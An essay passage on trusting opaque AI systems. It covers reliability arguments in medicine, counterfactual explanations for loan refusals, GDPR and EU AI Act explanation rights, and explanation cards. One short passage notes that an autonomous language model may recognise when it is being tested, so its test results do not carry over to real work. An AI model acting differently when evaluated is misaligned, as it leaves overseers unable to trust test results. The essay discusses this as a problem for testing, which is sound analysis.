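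Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, accept this distinction but think it is hard to maintain in medicine. A program that seems only to diagnose may contain someone's idea of a normal body. One that recommends chemotherapy may have built-in assumptions about how much pain a longer life is worth. If the program is opaque, neither doctor nor patient can easily identify those assumptions, and the patient may consent to a treatment that reflects somebody else's priorities.

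Durán and Jongsma anticipated part of this worry. They blame the lack of choice rather than the opacity, and suggest that programs list several suitable treatments with their risks and side effects. That helps, but a ranked list can rest on the same hidden assumptions as a single recommendation. It would be safer for the program to predict survival, pain and side effects separately for each treatment, and let the patient rank them. The program would then no longer contain the assumptions about pain and longevity. The labels on the training data could still reflect an idea of what is normal, but the hospital could check the developer's documents for that without examining the network's inner workings.

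### Does a good record last?

Véliz and colleagues point out that aspirin, which doctors also used before they understood it, works the same way every year, whereas many programs change as they receive new data. The world can also change around a program that stays the same. They imagine a toxic factory that causes severe cancers in one district. A program learns to diagnose serious cancer when a patient from that district has an unclear scan, and at first it is right. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the program may go on diagnosing serious cancer there, and patients may have operations they don't need. The mistake is hard to notice because a patient who has lost a harmless tumour looks like one who has been cured. Véliz and colleagues think that only randomised trials, not the indicators, would reveal it.

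Grote makes a related objection to London's argument. If a drug trial includes the right mix of patients, doctors can often expect similar effects elsewhere, though philosophers disagree about how far this holds. But a program may do much worse at another hospital in the same city because the cameras or the patients are different. One system for detecting eye disease in diabetics outperformed specialists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many of the images unusable.

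These objections count against relying on one old trial, but London's standard also requires varied tests and continued auditing. They do show that his standard is harder to meet than the comparison with drugs suggests. A hospital may have to retest an intelligent system after changing its light bulbs, which it doesn't have to do with a drug.

In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) describe the indicators as an open list that others can add to and rank. They would accept a measure of the program's uncertainty, for example. They say that trust comes in degrees that depend on how well a system does on each indicator. They also call their account a genuine alternative to transparency. This answers a question from Véliz and colleagues, who had noticed that the original article says in one place that trust doesn't require transparency and in another that transparency is necessary.

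The reply makes the position more believable but harder to apply, because a hospital must either switch the program on or leave it off. In 2023, Grote still considered computational reliabilism a promising research programme, not yet a complete theory.

Durán and Jongsma also say that doctors needn't be programmers, but should understand the data that goes into the system, judge whether its output is reasonable, and notice if their own skills are declining. A radiologist can meet these requirements when she and the software are about equally good at reading the same film. Meeting them is much harder when a program predicts kidney failure two days ahead from a huge number of entries in a patient's record. A doctor surprised by the prediction may have no way to tell whether it is wrong or based on something she missed.

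### What a doctor gains from reasons

Many arguments for transparency in medicine concern what doctors owe their patients. A patient told that she needs surgery will ask why, and "the computer is usually right" is a poor answer. Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors have to explain the proposed treatment and its consequences, not the algorithm. They compare the algorithm to an MRI scanner, which doctors use without being able to explain fully how it works.

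The comparison with scanners leaves something out. A doctor can point to the tumour on an MRI image. Lithium is a closer parallel to a black box, but a doctor who prescribes it still knows which condition the trials studied, what kinds of patient took part and how many improved, and can compare her patient with them. A trial of an AI system that recommends treatments measures how patients do on average when doctors follow its advice. The system may recommend something different for each patient, so the trial may say little about this recommendation for this patient. The difficulty is smaller for a program that answers the same question about every film. (What a patient or loan applicant has a right to be told is a further issue, which the next section takes up.)

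In *Critical Engagement*, Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025) give a different reason for wanting transparency: it can make doctors better at their work. In their example, a doctor favours one treatment and the AI another. She sees that the AI took account of the patient's ethnicity, looks into it, and finds a linked genetic risk she had overlooked. If she had deferred to an opaque AI, the patient would have received the same treatment, but the doctor would not have learned to consider this risk in future patients.

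They also mention a real case involving cardiac arrest patients who had been treated with a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. A model linked these patients' outcomes to creatinine, which doctors measure to check the kidneys. The finding led researchers to develop a new score, which includes creatinine, for deciding who should receive this treatment. London's warning applies here because the link might not be causal, but it could still suggest what to study next.

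Lim and colleagues consider critical engagement one reason to prefer transparent medical AI, but not to require it, and they would weigh it against any loss of accuracy. They accept that reliability and fairness can in principle be tested from outside the system. Their argument also requires explanations that closely match how the model works, and they leave open whether this is possible for any black box worth using. It also needs better evidence that doctors do engage critically. In most of the experiments described earlier, explanations made people agree with an AI more often without helping them spot its mistakes, though few participants were doctors and most had little time to learn.

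### Are people any easier to understand?

London's remark about doctors' judgments fits a larger argument that Zerilli and colleagues made in 2019 against holding machines to a higher standard of explanation than people. People often don't know why they made a decision and invent plausible reasons afterwards. If we accept such reasons from a judge or a doctor, they argued, it is unfair to demand a complete and accurate account from a machine.

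*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes the evidence often cited for this view. Johansson and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

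Peters replies that giving a reason affects what people do next. When participants chose again between the same two faces, those who had been tricked tended to pick the one they had defended. In a similar experiment on political opinions, the researchers misled people about which view they had expressed. People often kept the new view for at least a week, especially if they had given reasons for it. Peters thinks that people commit themselves to the reasons they state, partly because others will criticise them for inconsistency. A manager who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience will try to apply that standard to the next applicant. A post-hoc explanation has no such effect on the model it describes. If the explanation lists age as the basis for a prediction of reoffending when the program used ethnicity, the explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices.

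This is a real difference between people and the systems Peters had in mind, but the evidence that it matters is weak. The experiments show that people stick to choices they have defended, but not that the stated reason starts to guide their other choices. The manager might remain sure that she was right to reject the first applicant and still make an exception for an inexperienced graduate of her old university. Peters infers that people mostly live up to their reasons from how seldom others accuse them of inconsistency, but a rejected applicant never sees the other 200 files, so she can't tell whether the manager was consistent. Even if the manager does follow the stated reason in later decisions, that doesn't help the first applicant, for whom it was false. Peters knew of no study that had compared how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions.

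The contrast is also less sharp than it was in 2022, because many language models now write out reasoning that can influence their answers. But what a model writes about one loan applicant won't affect its decision about the next unless someone gives it that reasoning again.

Even if people were as opaque as machines, that would not show that any particular machine deserves trust. We trust surgeons mainly because they have passed exams, colleagues watch them work, and they can lose their licence, rather than because they can describe their own thinking. The double-standard argument removes one objection to black boxes, but relying on one still has to be justified by its record and by the people who answer for it. Grote also reports Günther and Kasirzadeh's reply that technical systems fail because people designed them badly, and that correcting the design requires access to the technical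 details. This gives developers a reason to examine how a system works, whatever we expect of judges.

### Can good judgment take the place of understanding?

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, want users to get to know an opaque system as a handler gets to know a dog, by learning to recognise when it is in a situation it can't handle. They don't think this skill can be reduced to rules. Their examples are mostly military, though they think the argument applies to medicine too. A targeting system, for instance, might correctly identify an enemy soldier but miss that he is bathing, a detail that could make a human hesitate to shoot.

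Wood and Rebera's default is not to use an opaque system unless it clearly improves matters. They also treat judgment as a resource that runs out. A commander who can manage the present threats but expects to be overwhelmed if a second front opens might let an opaque system intercept incoming missiles so that she can think about everything else. To keep people from losing their skills, Wood and Rebera suggest that anyone who has delegated tasks should end the day with almost no capacity for judgment left, because otherwise she delegated more than she needed to.

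That seems a dangerous rule, because she could be too exhausted to handle an emergency at the end of the day. It also makes the decision depend too much on how tired she is. If a system has proved better than she is at intercepting missiles, she should use it when she is fresh as well.

Wood and Rebera offer no experiments showing that experienced users can sense when an opaque system is about to fail. The workers who learned to predict the errors of the AI called Marvin saw the right answer after every round, and did well only when its errors followed a simple pattern. A dog handler gets such feedback all day, but a commander whose system misidentifies a target may never find out. This kind of judgment probably improves with practice when mistakes soon become obvious, but elsewhere users may become more confident without becoming more accurate. Wood and Rebera present judgment as an addition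 to technical safeguards and institutional rules, which is a more defensible role for it.

### Where the argument holds

London's argument depends mostly on the assumption that a system will perform as well in use as it did in its tests. Even if he is right about lithium, mistaken theories and doctors' intuition, a hospital would have no reason to trust software that it had tested on patients unlike those it treats.

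Trusting a system because of its proven reliability is most reasonable when it does one job and people soon find out whether it was right. X-ray software can meet those conditions if the hospital tests it on its own films, counts the errors on bedside films separately, and repeats the test when the equipment changes. A radiologist who then relies on it is no less justified than a doctor who prescribes lithium without knowing exactly how it works. The argument is weaker for a program that predicts reoffending, because a court never learns what the people it kept in prison would have done if released.

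The case for trusting a system because of its proven reliability is weakest for a language model that acts by itself and can recognise a test. Testing the model in real work would avoid the problem of it recognising the test, but any disaster would affect real people. To be 95% confident that the model does something disastrous in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, a company would have to watch it complete about 30,000 real tasks without a disaster.

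## What explanation is owed to a person the decision affects?

Thorough testing may give a bank good reason to trust its lending model, but a customer whom the model refuses still needs an answer about her own case. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 1,000 people apply for loans, of whom 900 would repay and 100 would default. The model refuses 60 of the people who would repay and accepts 20 who would default, so it decides correctly for 920 applicants, or 92%. But 60 of its 140 refusals, or 43%, are mistakes. A refused customer who hears that the model is 92% accurate will probably overestimate the chance that her refusal was correct.

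Even if she knew the 43%, she wouldn't know whether she was one of the 60, how to prove it to the bank, or what she would have to change to get a loan next year.

### Knowing what to change

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, argues that opaque decisions can damage people's autonomy, their ability to shape their lives according to their own plans and goals. Vaassen defines a system as opaque to someone to the extent that she can't grasp what caused its outputs, where a cause is anything that makes a difference to them. If better references would have raised a job applicant's chances, with everything else in her application unchanged, then her poor references help to explain why she didn't get the job. She doesn't need to know how the program represents the importance of references, or whether its code mentions them at all.

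Vaassen imagines a program called GOV-1 that uses a questionnaire to handle all applications for government jobs. No team of people or rival program chooses better candidates. Applicants can ask for a different, non-AI system to reconsider their case, the government answers for any mistakes, and people trust the results. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers. A student who hopes for a government job can't tell whether to keep her role in the student union or give it up for an extra maths course. She also can't judge how much time she can spend on friends or on learning the sitar without hurting her chances.

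The example is useful because it isolates one complaint about opaque systems from most of the others. It also suggests that an explanation in a rejection letter may come too late. The student had to choose between the union and the maths course years before she applied, so she needed to know then what GOV-1 would look for. Vaassen notes that explanations of this kind can be available in advance.

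Telling people what counts could encourage the gaming described earlier. For instance, students might study abroad only because GOV-1 favours applicants who have done so. The government may still owe students this information, since they are planning years of their lives around the criteria, but it might have to accept somewhat worse appointments.

Vaassen's argument is also weaker when people can't change what counted against them. If a bank refuses a 22-year-old because she is under 25, she can plan around the rule once she knows it, but she can't meet it any sooner. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues more broadly that people need explanations to act within institutions and to hold those institutions to account. Her view also gives the 22-year-old a claim to an explanation, because she could use it to complain to a regulator or campaign against the rule.

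Neither argument requires the bank to explain everything. Vaassen describes a rejected applicant who learns that her application activated node 64879508 of a network, which activated one node and inhibited another. This could be true, but she couldn't do anything with it. Some facts about inputs and outputs are nearly as useless. For example, a Twitter name without numerals might raise the chances of white women with foreign law degrees by 0.02% and make no difference to anyone else. Knowing that almost nobody gets a government job without a university degree would be much more useful. Vaassen therefore thinks people need to know the patterns that hold across most of the situations in which an organisation will use the system. Researchers can often find these by changing the inputs and recording the outputs, without examining the system's internal workings.

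### What would have changed the answer?

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to a person's data that would have led to a different decision. Wachter and colleagues introduced the method in 2017. Suppose a bank grants a loan if

$$2\times\text{income in tens of thousands}-3\times\text{missed payments}\ \ge\ 4$$

A customer who earns 40,000 and has missed two payments scores $2\times4-3\times2=2$, so the bank refuses her. She would have got the loan if she had earned 50,000 (a score of 4) or missed only one payment (a score of 5).

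The bank can check both statements by rerunning the rule with the altered figures, and it could do the same with a neural network that nobody can read. A counterfactual is therefore more likely to be faithful than the post-hoc attributions described earlier, at least about the one altered case. The statement about missed payments could help the customer contest the refusal if one of the two payments was somebody else's. The statement about income would be more useful for planning.

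Many other changes would also have got her the loan. The table shows the lowest income that is enough for each number of missed payments.

| Missed payments | Lowest income that gets a loan |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 |
| 1 | 35,000 |
| 2 | 50,000 |
| 3 | 65,000 |

The bank could simply print this table, and any applicant could see from it that each missed payment is as bad as 15,000 less income. A model with 50 factors would need a table far too big to print, so the bank has to choose which changes to mention. Software usually looks for the smallest change that works. If $x$ is the customer's data, $x'$ is the altered data, $f$ is the score and $d$ is a measure of distance, it solves

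$$\min_{x'}\ d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')\ge 4$$

The answer depends on how the bank measures distance, because the lending rule doesn't determine how many missed payments are equivalent to 10,000 of income. One option is to divide each change by how much that factor typically varies between applicants. Suppose missed payments typically vary by 1 and incomes by 20,000. Then one missed payment is a distance of 1 and the extra 10,000 is a distance of 0.5, so the software recommends a higher income. If incomes typically vary by only 5,000, the extra 10,000 is a distance of 2, and the software mentions the missed payment instead, even though the customer and the lending rule are the same.

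The smallest change by such a measure may not be the easiest for her. Vaassen points out that family circumstances might make it easier for someone to find a better-paid job than to move to another district. It would be better to give people several realistic options and let them choose, though Vaassen leaves open whether this is practical.

Some changes aren't possible. The customer can't undo a missed payment, for example. But if the bank counts only payments missed in the last three years, she could wait until the older one no longer counts, and the bank could tell her when that will be.

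The choice of explanation can also mislead. Suppose the bank deducts 2 points from anyone who lives in a certain district. A resident who earns 40,000 and has missed one payment scores $8-3-2=3$, and the bank refuses him. It tells him that he would have got the loan with an income of 45,000, which is true, since he would then have scored 4. But he would also have got it with his present income if he had lived outside the district. A bank worried about discrimination claims would have a reason to mention only the income.

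People also read more into these explanations than they contain. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. Her bank refuses her a loan and suggests that she raise the balance to $14,000. She works out that if her income rises to $55,000, she can save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that a higher income, a balance above $14,000 and being two years older won't count against her. Those assumptions would be safe with the simple lending rule above. But a more complicated model might approve her at exactly $14,000 and refuse her at $15,000, and she couldn't tell from the explanation which kind the bank uses.

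Günther and colleagues call a counterfactual *stable* if the outcome stays favourable when each factor moves a little in either direction. Even the simple rule can produce unstable counterfactuals. The smallest increase in income that works takes the customer only to the edge of approval, and at 49,900 she would score 3.98 and fail. If the bank told her to aim for 52,000, she would have a margin of 2,000. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual isn't informative, in a precise mathematical sense, if it is unstable and the same change wouldn't reliably work for very similar applicants. Such a counterfactual is true of one imaginary applicant but isn't a reliable guide to how the model treats anyone else.

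### Can people contest what they don't understand?

Walmsley suggests that people should at least be able to challenge a system's output when nobody can explain how the system reached it. He thinks developers can partly build in this ability through reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a system adjusts its behaviour in response to feedback. He also wants organisations to provide for challenges when they decide how to use a system.

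In two of his examples, outsiders or staff corrected a system by looking at its output. Google Translate used to turn Turkish sentences with a gender-neutral pronoun into "he is a doctor" and "she is a nurse", and now offers more than one translation. Amazon scrapped a recruitment tool that had learned to mark down CVs containing words associated with women. But a woman rejected once by such a tool would have no other results to compare with her own.

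A right to challenge decisions also doesn't help the student planning her career. Applicants could appeal against GOV-1's decisions, but she still didn't know which course to take.

Esposito (2023), in *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, questions the assumption that an explanation has to reveal how a system works. Following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, she holds that people never have access to one another's thoughts and that each makes their own sense of what the other says. A colleague can explain a decision without telling us anything about her neurons. She rewords it to suit our question, and the explanation succeeds if we understand enough to respond, object or elaborate. Esposito thinks machines could do the same, producing a different explanation for each person after the event. These explanations could draw on different information from what the machine used to reach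 its output.

Esposito is right that a refused customer doesn't need to see the inside of the model, but a false explanation could pass her test. The man in the penalised district understood that a higher income would have got him the loan, and he could have argued at length about his income. If the bank had told him that his income was the only problem, he would have understood that equally well, even though it was false. An explanation can leave out the mechanism, but it has to be right about what made the difference. Vaassen's account includes this requirement and is otherwise compatible with Esposito's, since neither requires access to the mechanism.

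How much a person needs to know in order to contest a decision depends on what she wants to argue.

| What the refused customer might argue | What she needs for it |
|---|---|
| One of the missed payments belongs to somebody else | The data the bank used about her |
| The bank calculated her score wrongly | Her data and the rule, or someone independent who can repeat the calculation |
| The bank shouldn't count missed payments so heavily, or shouldn't count where she lives | Which factors mattered, and roughly how much |
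| She missed both payments because she was in hospital | Which factors counted against her, and a person with the power to make an exception |

She could also ask the bank to review the decision without giving a reason. A careful reviewer might notice a mistake in her file, but a reviewer with the same file and score, and no argument from her, has little reason to decide differently. So people can contest a decision without understanding the model, as Walmsley says, but if they give no grounds, they depend on the reviewer to find the problem.

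The hospital case also shows that an explanation is sometimes worth little when nobody can receive the affected person's reply. If a clerk can only read out the score, it makes no difference how well the customer understands it.

### What European data protection law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation can still make such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and includes safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

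Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, people can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, and about its significance and likely consequences for them. For years it was unclear what this covered. A right to an explanation of the particular decision appears in recital 71, part of the preamble, but not in Article 22. Vaassen, relying on Wachter and colleagues, concluded in 2022 that the GDPR didn't give people a right to have individual decisions explained.

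A dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract led to a clearer answer in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile operator had refused the contract to a customer, known as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good.

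The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK meaningful information. The agency went to court, claiming that a trade secret protected it from telling her more. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". Even if this is true, it is a poor explanation, because a customer who learns that her age and address counted equally still doesn't know whether either helped or hurt her, or by how much.

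In 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, thought the agency had already done enough. CK sued again, and the next court asked an expert what the agency ought to disclose. The expert listed the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the agency should also provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information. The Austrian court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

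According to the press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 that an organisation must describe the procedure and principles it applied in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used and how. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is essentially a counterfactual explanation, though the Court didn't require one in every case.

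The Court also held that handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it isn't a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The lending rule above is so short that many customers could use it as it stands. But if a formula had 200 factors, few customers could work out which of them had made the difference.

A customer can't easily check a short explanation, which was the expert's concern. The ruling offers some protection against a plausible but false account, because CK can require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied", as the German data protection site datenschutz notizen quotes it. If the agency claims that the information includes a trade secret, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much CK may see. A national rule that normally denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austria's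 did, is incompatible with the GDPR. CK is therefore better placed than Loomis, who never learned how COMPAS weighed his answers.

These rights still apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. Vaassen worried that a company could avoid them by involving a person in some minor way. The Court had already made this harder in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. So an agency's score may still fall under Article 22 even if the lender has an employee sign the refusal. If the employee actually weighs the score against other evidence, the customer may have to rely on another legal provision for a right to an explanation.

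### Two kinds of explanation in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for the organisations that use high-risk systems and for the people those systems affect. The systems it classes as high-risk include those for uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, and certain systems built into products covered by the safety laws in Annex I.

| | Article 13 | Article 86 |
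|---|---|---|
| Who must inform whom | The provider informs the deployer | The deployer informs the affected person |
| What they must explain | The system's capabilities and limitations, and what the deployer needs to interpret its outputs and use them properly | The role the system played in the decision, and the main elements of the decision |
| When | In the instructions for use | When someone asks about a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects, and that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
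| Which systems | High-risk systems | Annex III systems, except those in critical infrastructure |

A bank could receive excellent instructions under Article 13, including error rates for every group of borrowers, but a customer it refuses might never see them. The right to an explanation in Article 86 is meant for her. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, points out that this right covers decisions based on a system's output even when a person is involved, so it covers cases that Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already give her the same right.

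It is less clear how much detail she can expect. "The system scored you 2, and we refuse anyone below 4" describes the system's role and arguably the main element of the decision, but she couldn't do much with it. The Court of Justice's reading of "meaningful information" in the GDPR might influence how judges interpret "clear and meaningful explanations" in Article 86.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Article 13, one of the postponed rules, will apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by Annex I. The amendments didn't change the wording of Article 13 or Article 86.

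The amendments didn't postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter of the Act. The general starting date was 2 August 2026, so people can apparently already use Article 86. But it refers to high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is uncertain whether a refused customer could rely on Article 86 before then.

Older systems may be exempt for longer. Under the amended Article 111(2), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Read literally, this would let a private bank keep using an unchanged older model and never have to explain its decisions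 under Article 86. Its customers could still rely on the GDPR if the decision was fully automated.

### Explanation cards

Customers may read too much into a bank's explanations, even when the bank wants to be clear. Günther and colleagues propose that the bank attach an *explanation card*, inspired by model cards, which gives the explanation, describes the conditions under which it holds, and warns against conclusions that don't follow. They make this the job of the organisation that provides the explanation because customers can't be expected to know how a model behaves around their own case.

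The example uses a decision tree trained on old German credit data. The card tells an applicant that the system refused her because she has no savings, and that she should open a savings account with 100 Deutschmarks. This advice will still work if she saves more, but not if she opens a checking account. Her housing and any other loans make no difference, but a new job or more dependants might change the result. The card also says that the system refuses similar applicants for the same reason if they are under 26 and a half, have no checking account and have saved less than 100 Deutschmarks.

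This is much more useful than just the advice to save 100 DM, because she might easily have opened a checking account at the same time. It also shows her that a checking account might count against her here, though most people would expect one to make a borrower look more reliable, and the card doesn't explain why. In Selbst and Barocas's terms, the model is no longer inscrutable to her on this point, but it is still nonintuitive. She would be justified in asking the bank to defend the rule, which she wouldn't have known about without the card.

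Günther and colleagues designed a second card for doctors who use SHAP, a tool that divides the credit for a prediction among the facts about a patient. In their example, a program predicts heart disease, and SHAP gives a 43-year-old patient's age a credit of −0.22, while age has a credit of about zero for patients of 53. A doctor can't conclude from this that the program would rate the patient as a higher risk if he were ten years older, because changing his age can also change the credit for other facts. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the credit for age rises by 0.22 while the credit for chest pain during exercise falls by 0.30. The predicted risk then falls by 0.08. The card shows how much the prediction actually changes when the program varies the age of similar patients. If the range is too wide, the doctor can see that she can't use the credits for age to predict the effect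 of a different age.

Günther and colleagues think such cards could help companies comply with Article 13 and give deployers material for the explanations that people can request under Article 86. They haven't yet tested whether the cards prevent misunderstandings. The card for doctors looks hard to read. The loan card is in plain language, but a list of conditions for a model with 50 factors could become as long as the lists of side effects in drug advertisements.

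The bank can also choose which counterfactual to put on the card. It could give the man in the penalised district an accurate card about his income that states precisely how far his income and missed payments could vary, but says nothing useful about where he lives. Requiring the card to list every factor that could have reversed the decision by itself would prevent this, at least for models with few factors.

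A card describes the model as it is on the day the bank issues it. A customer who spends two years saving may find that the bank has since retrained the model and now requires more savings. The bank could avoid this by promising to lend to anyone who meets the stated conditions within a fixed period. This promise would also give it a reason to check that those conditions make people more likely to repay.
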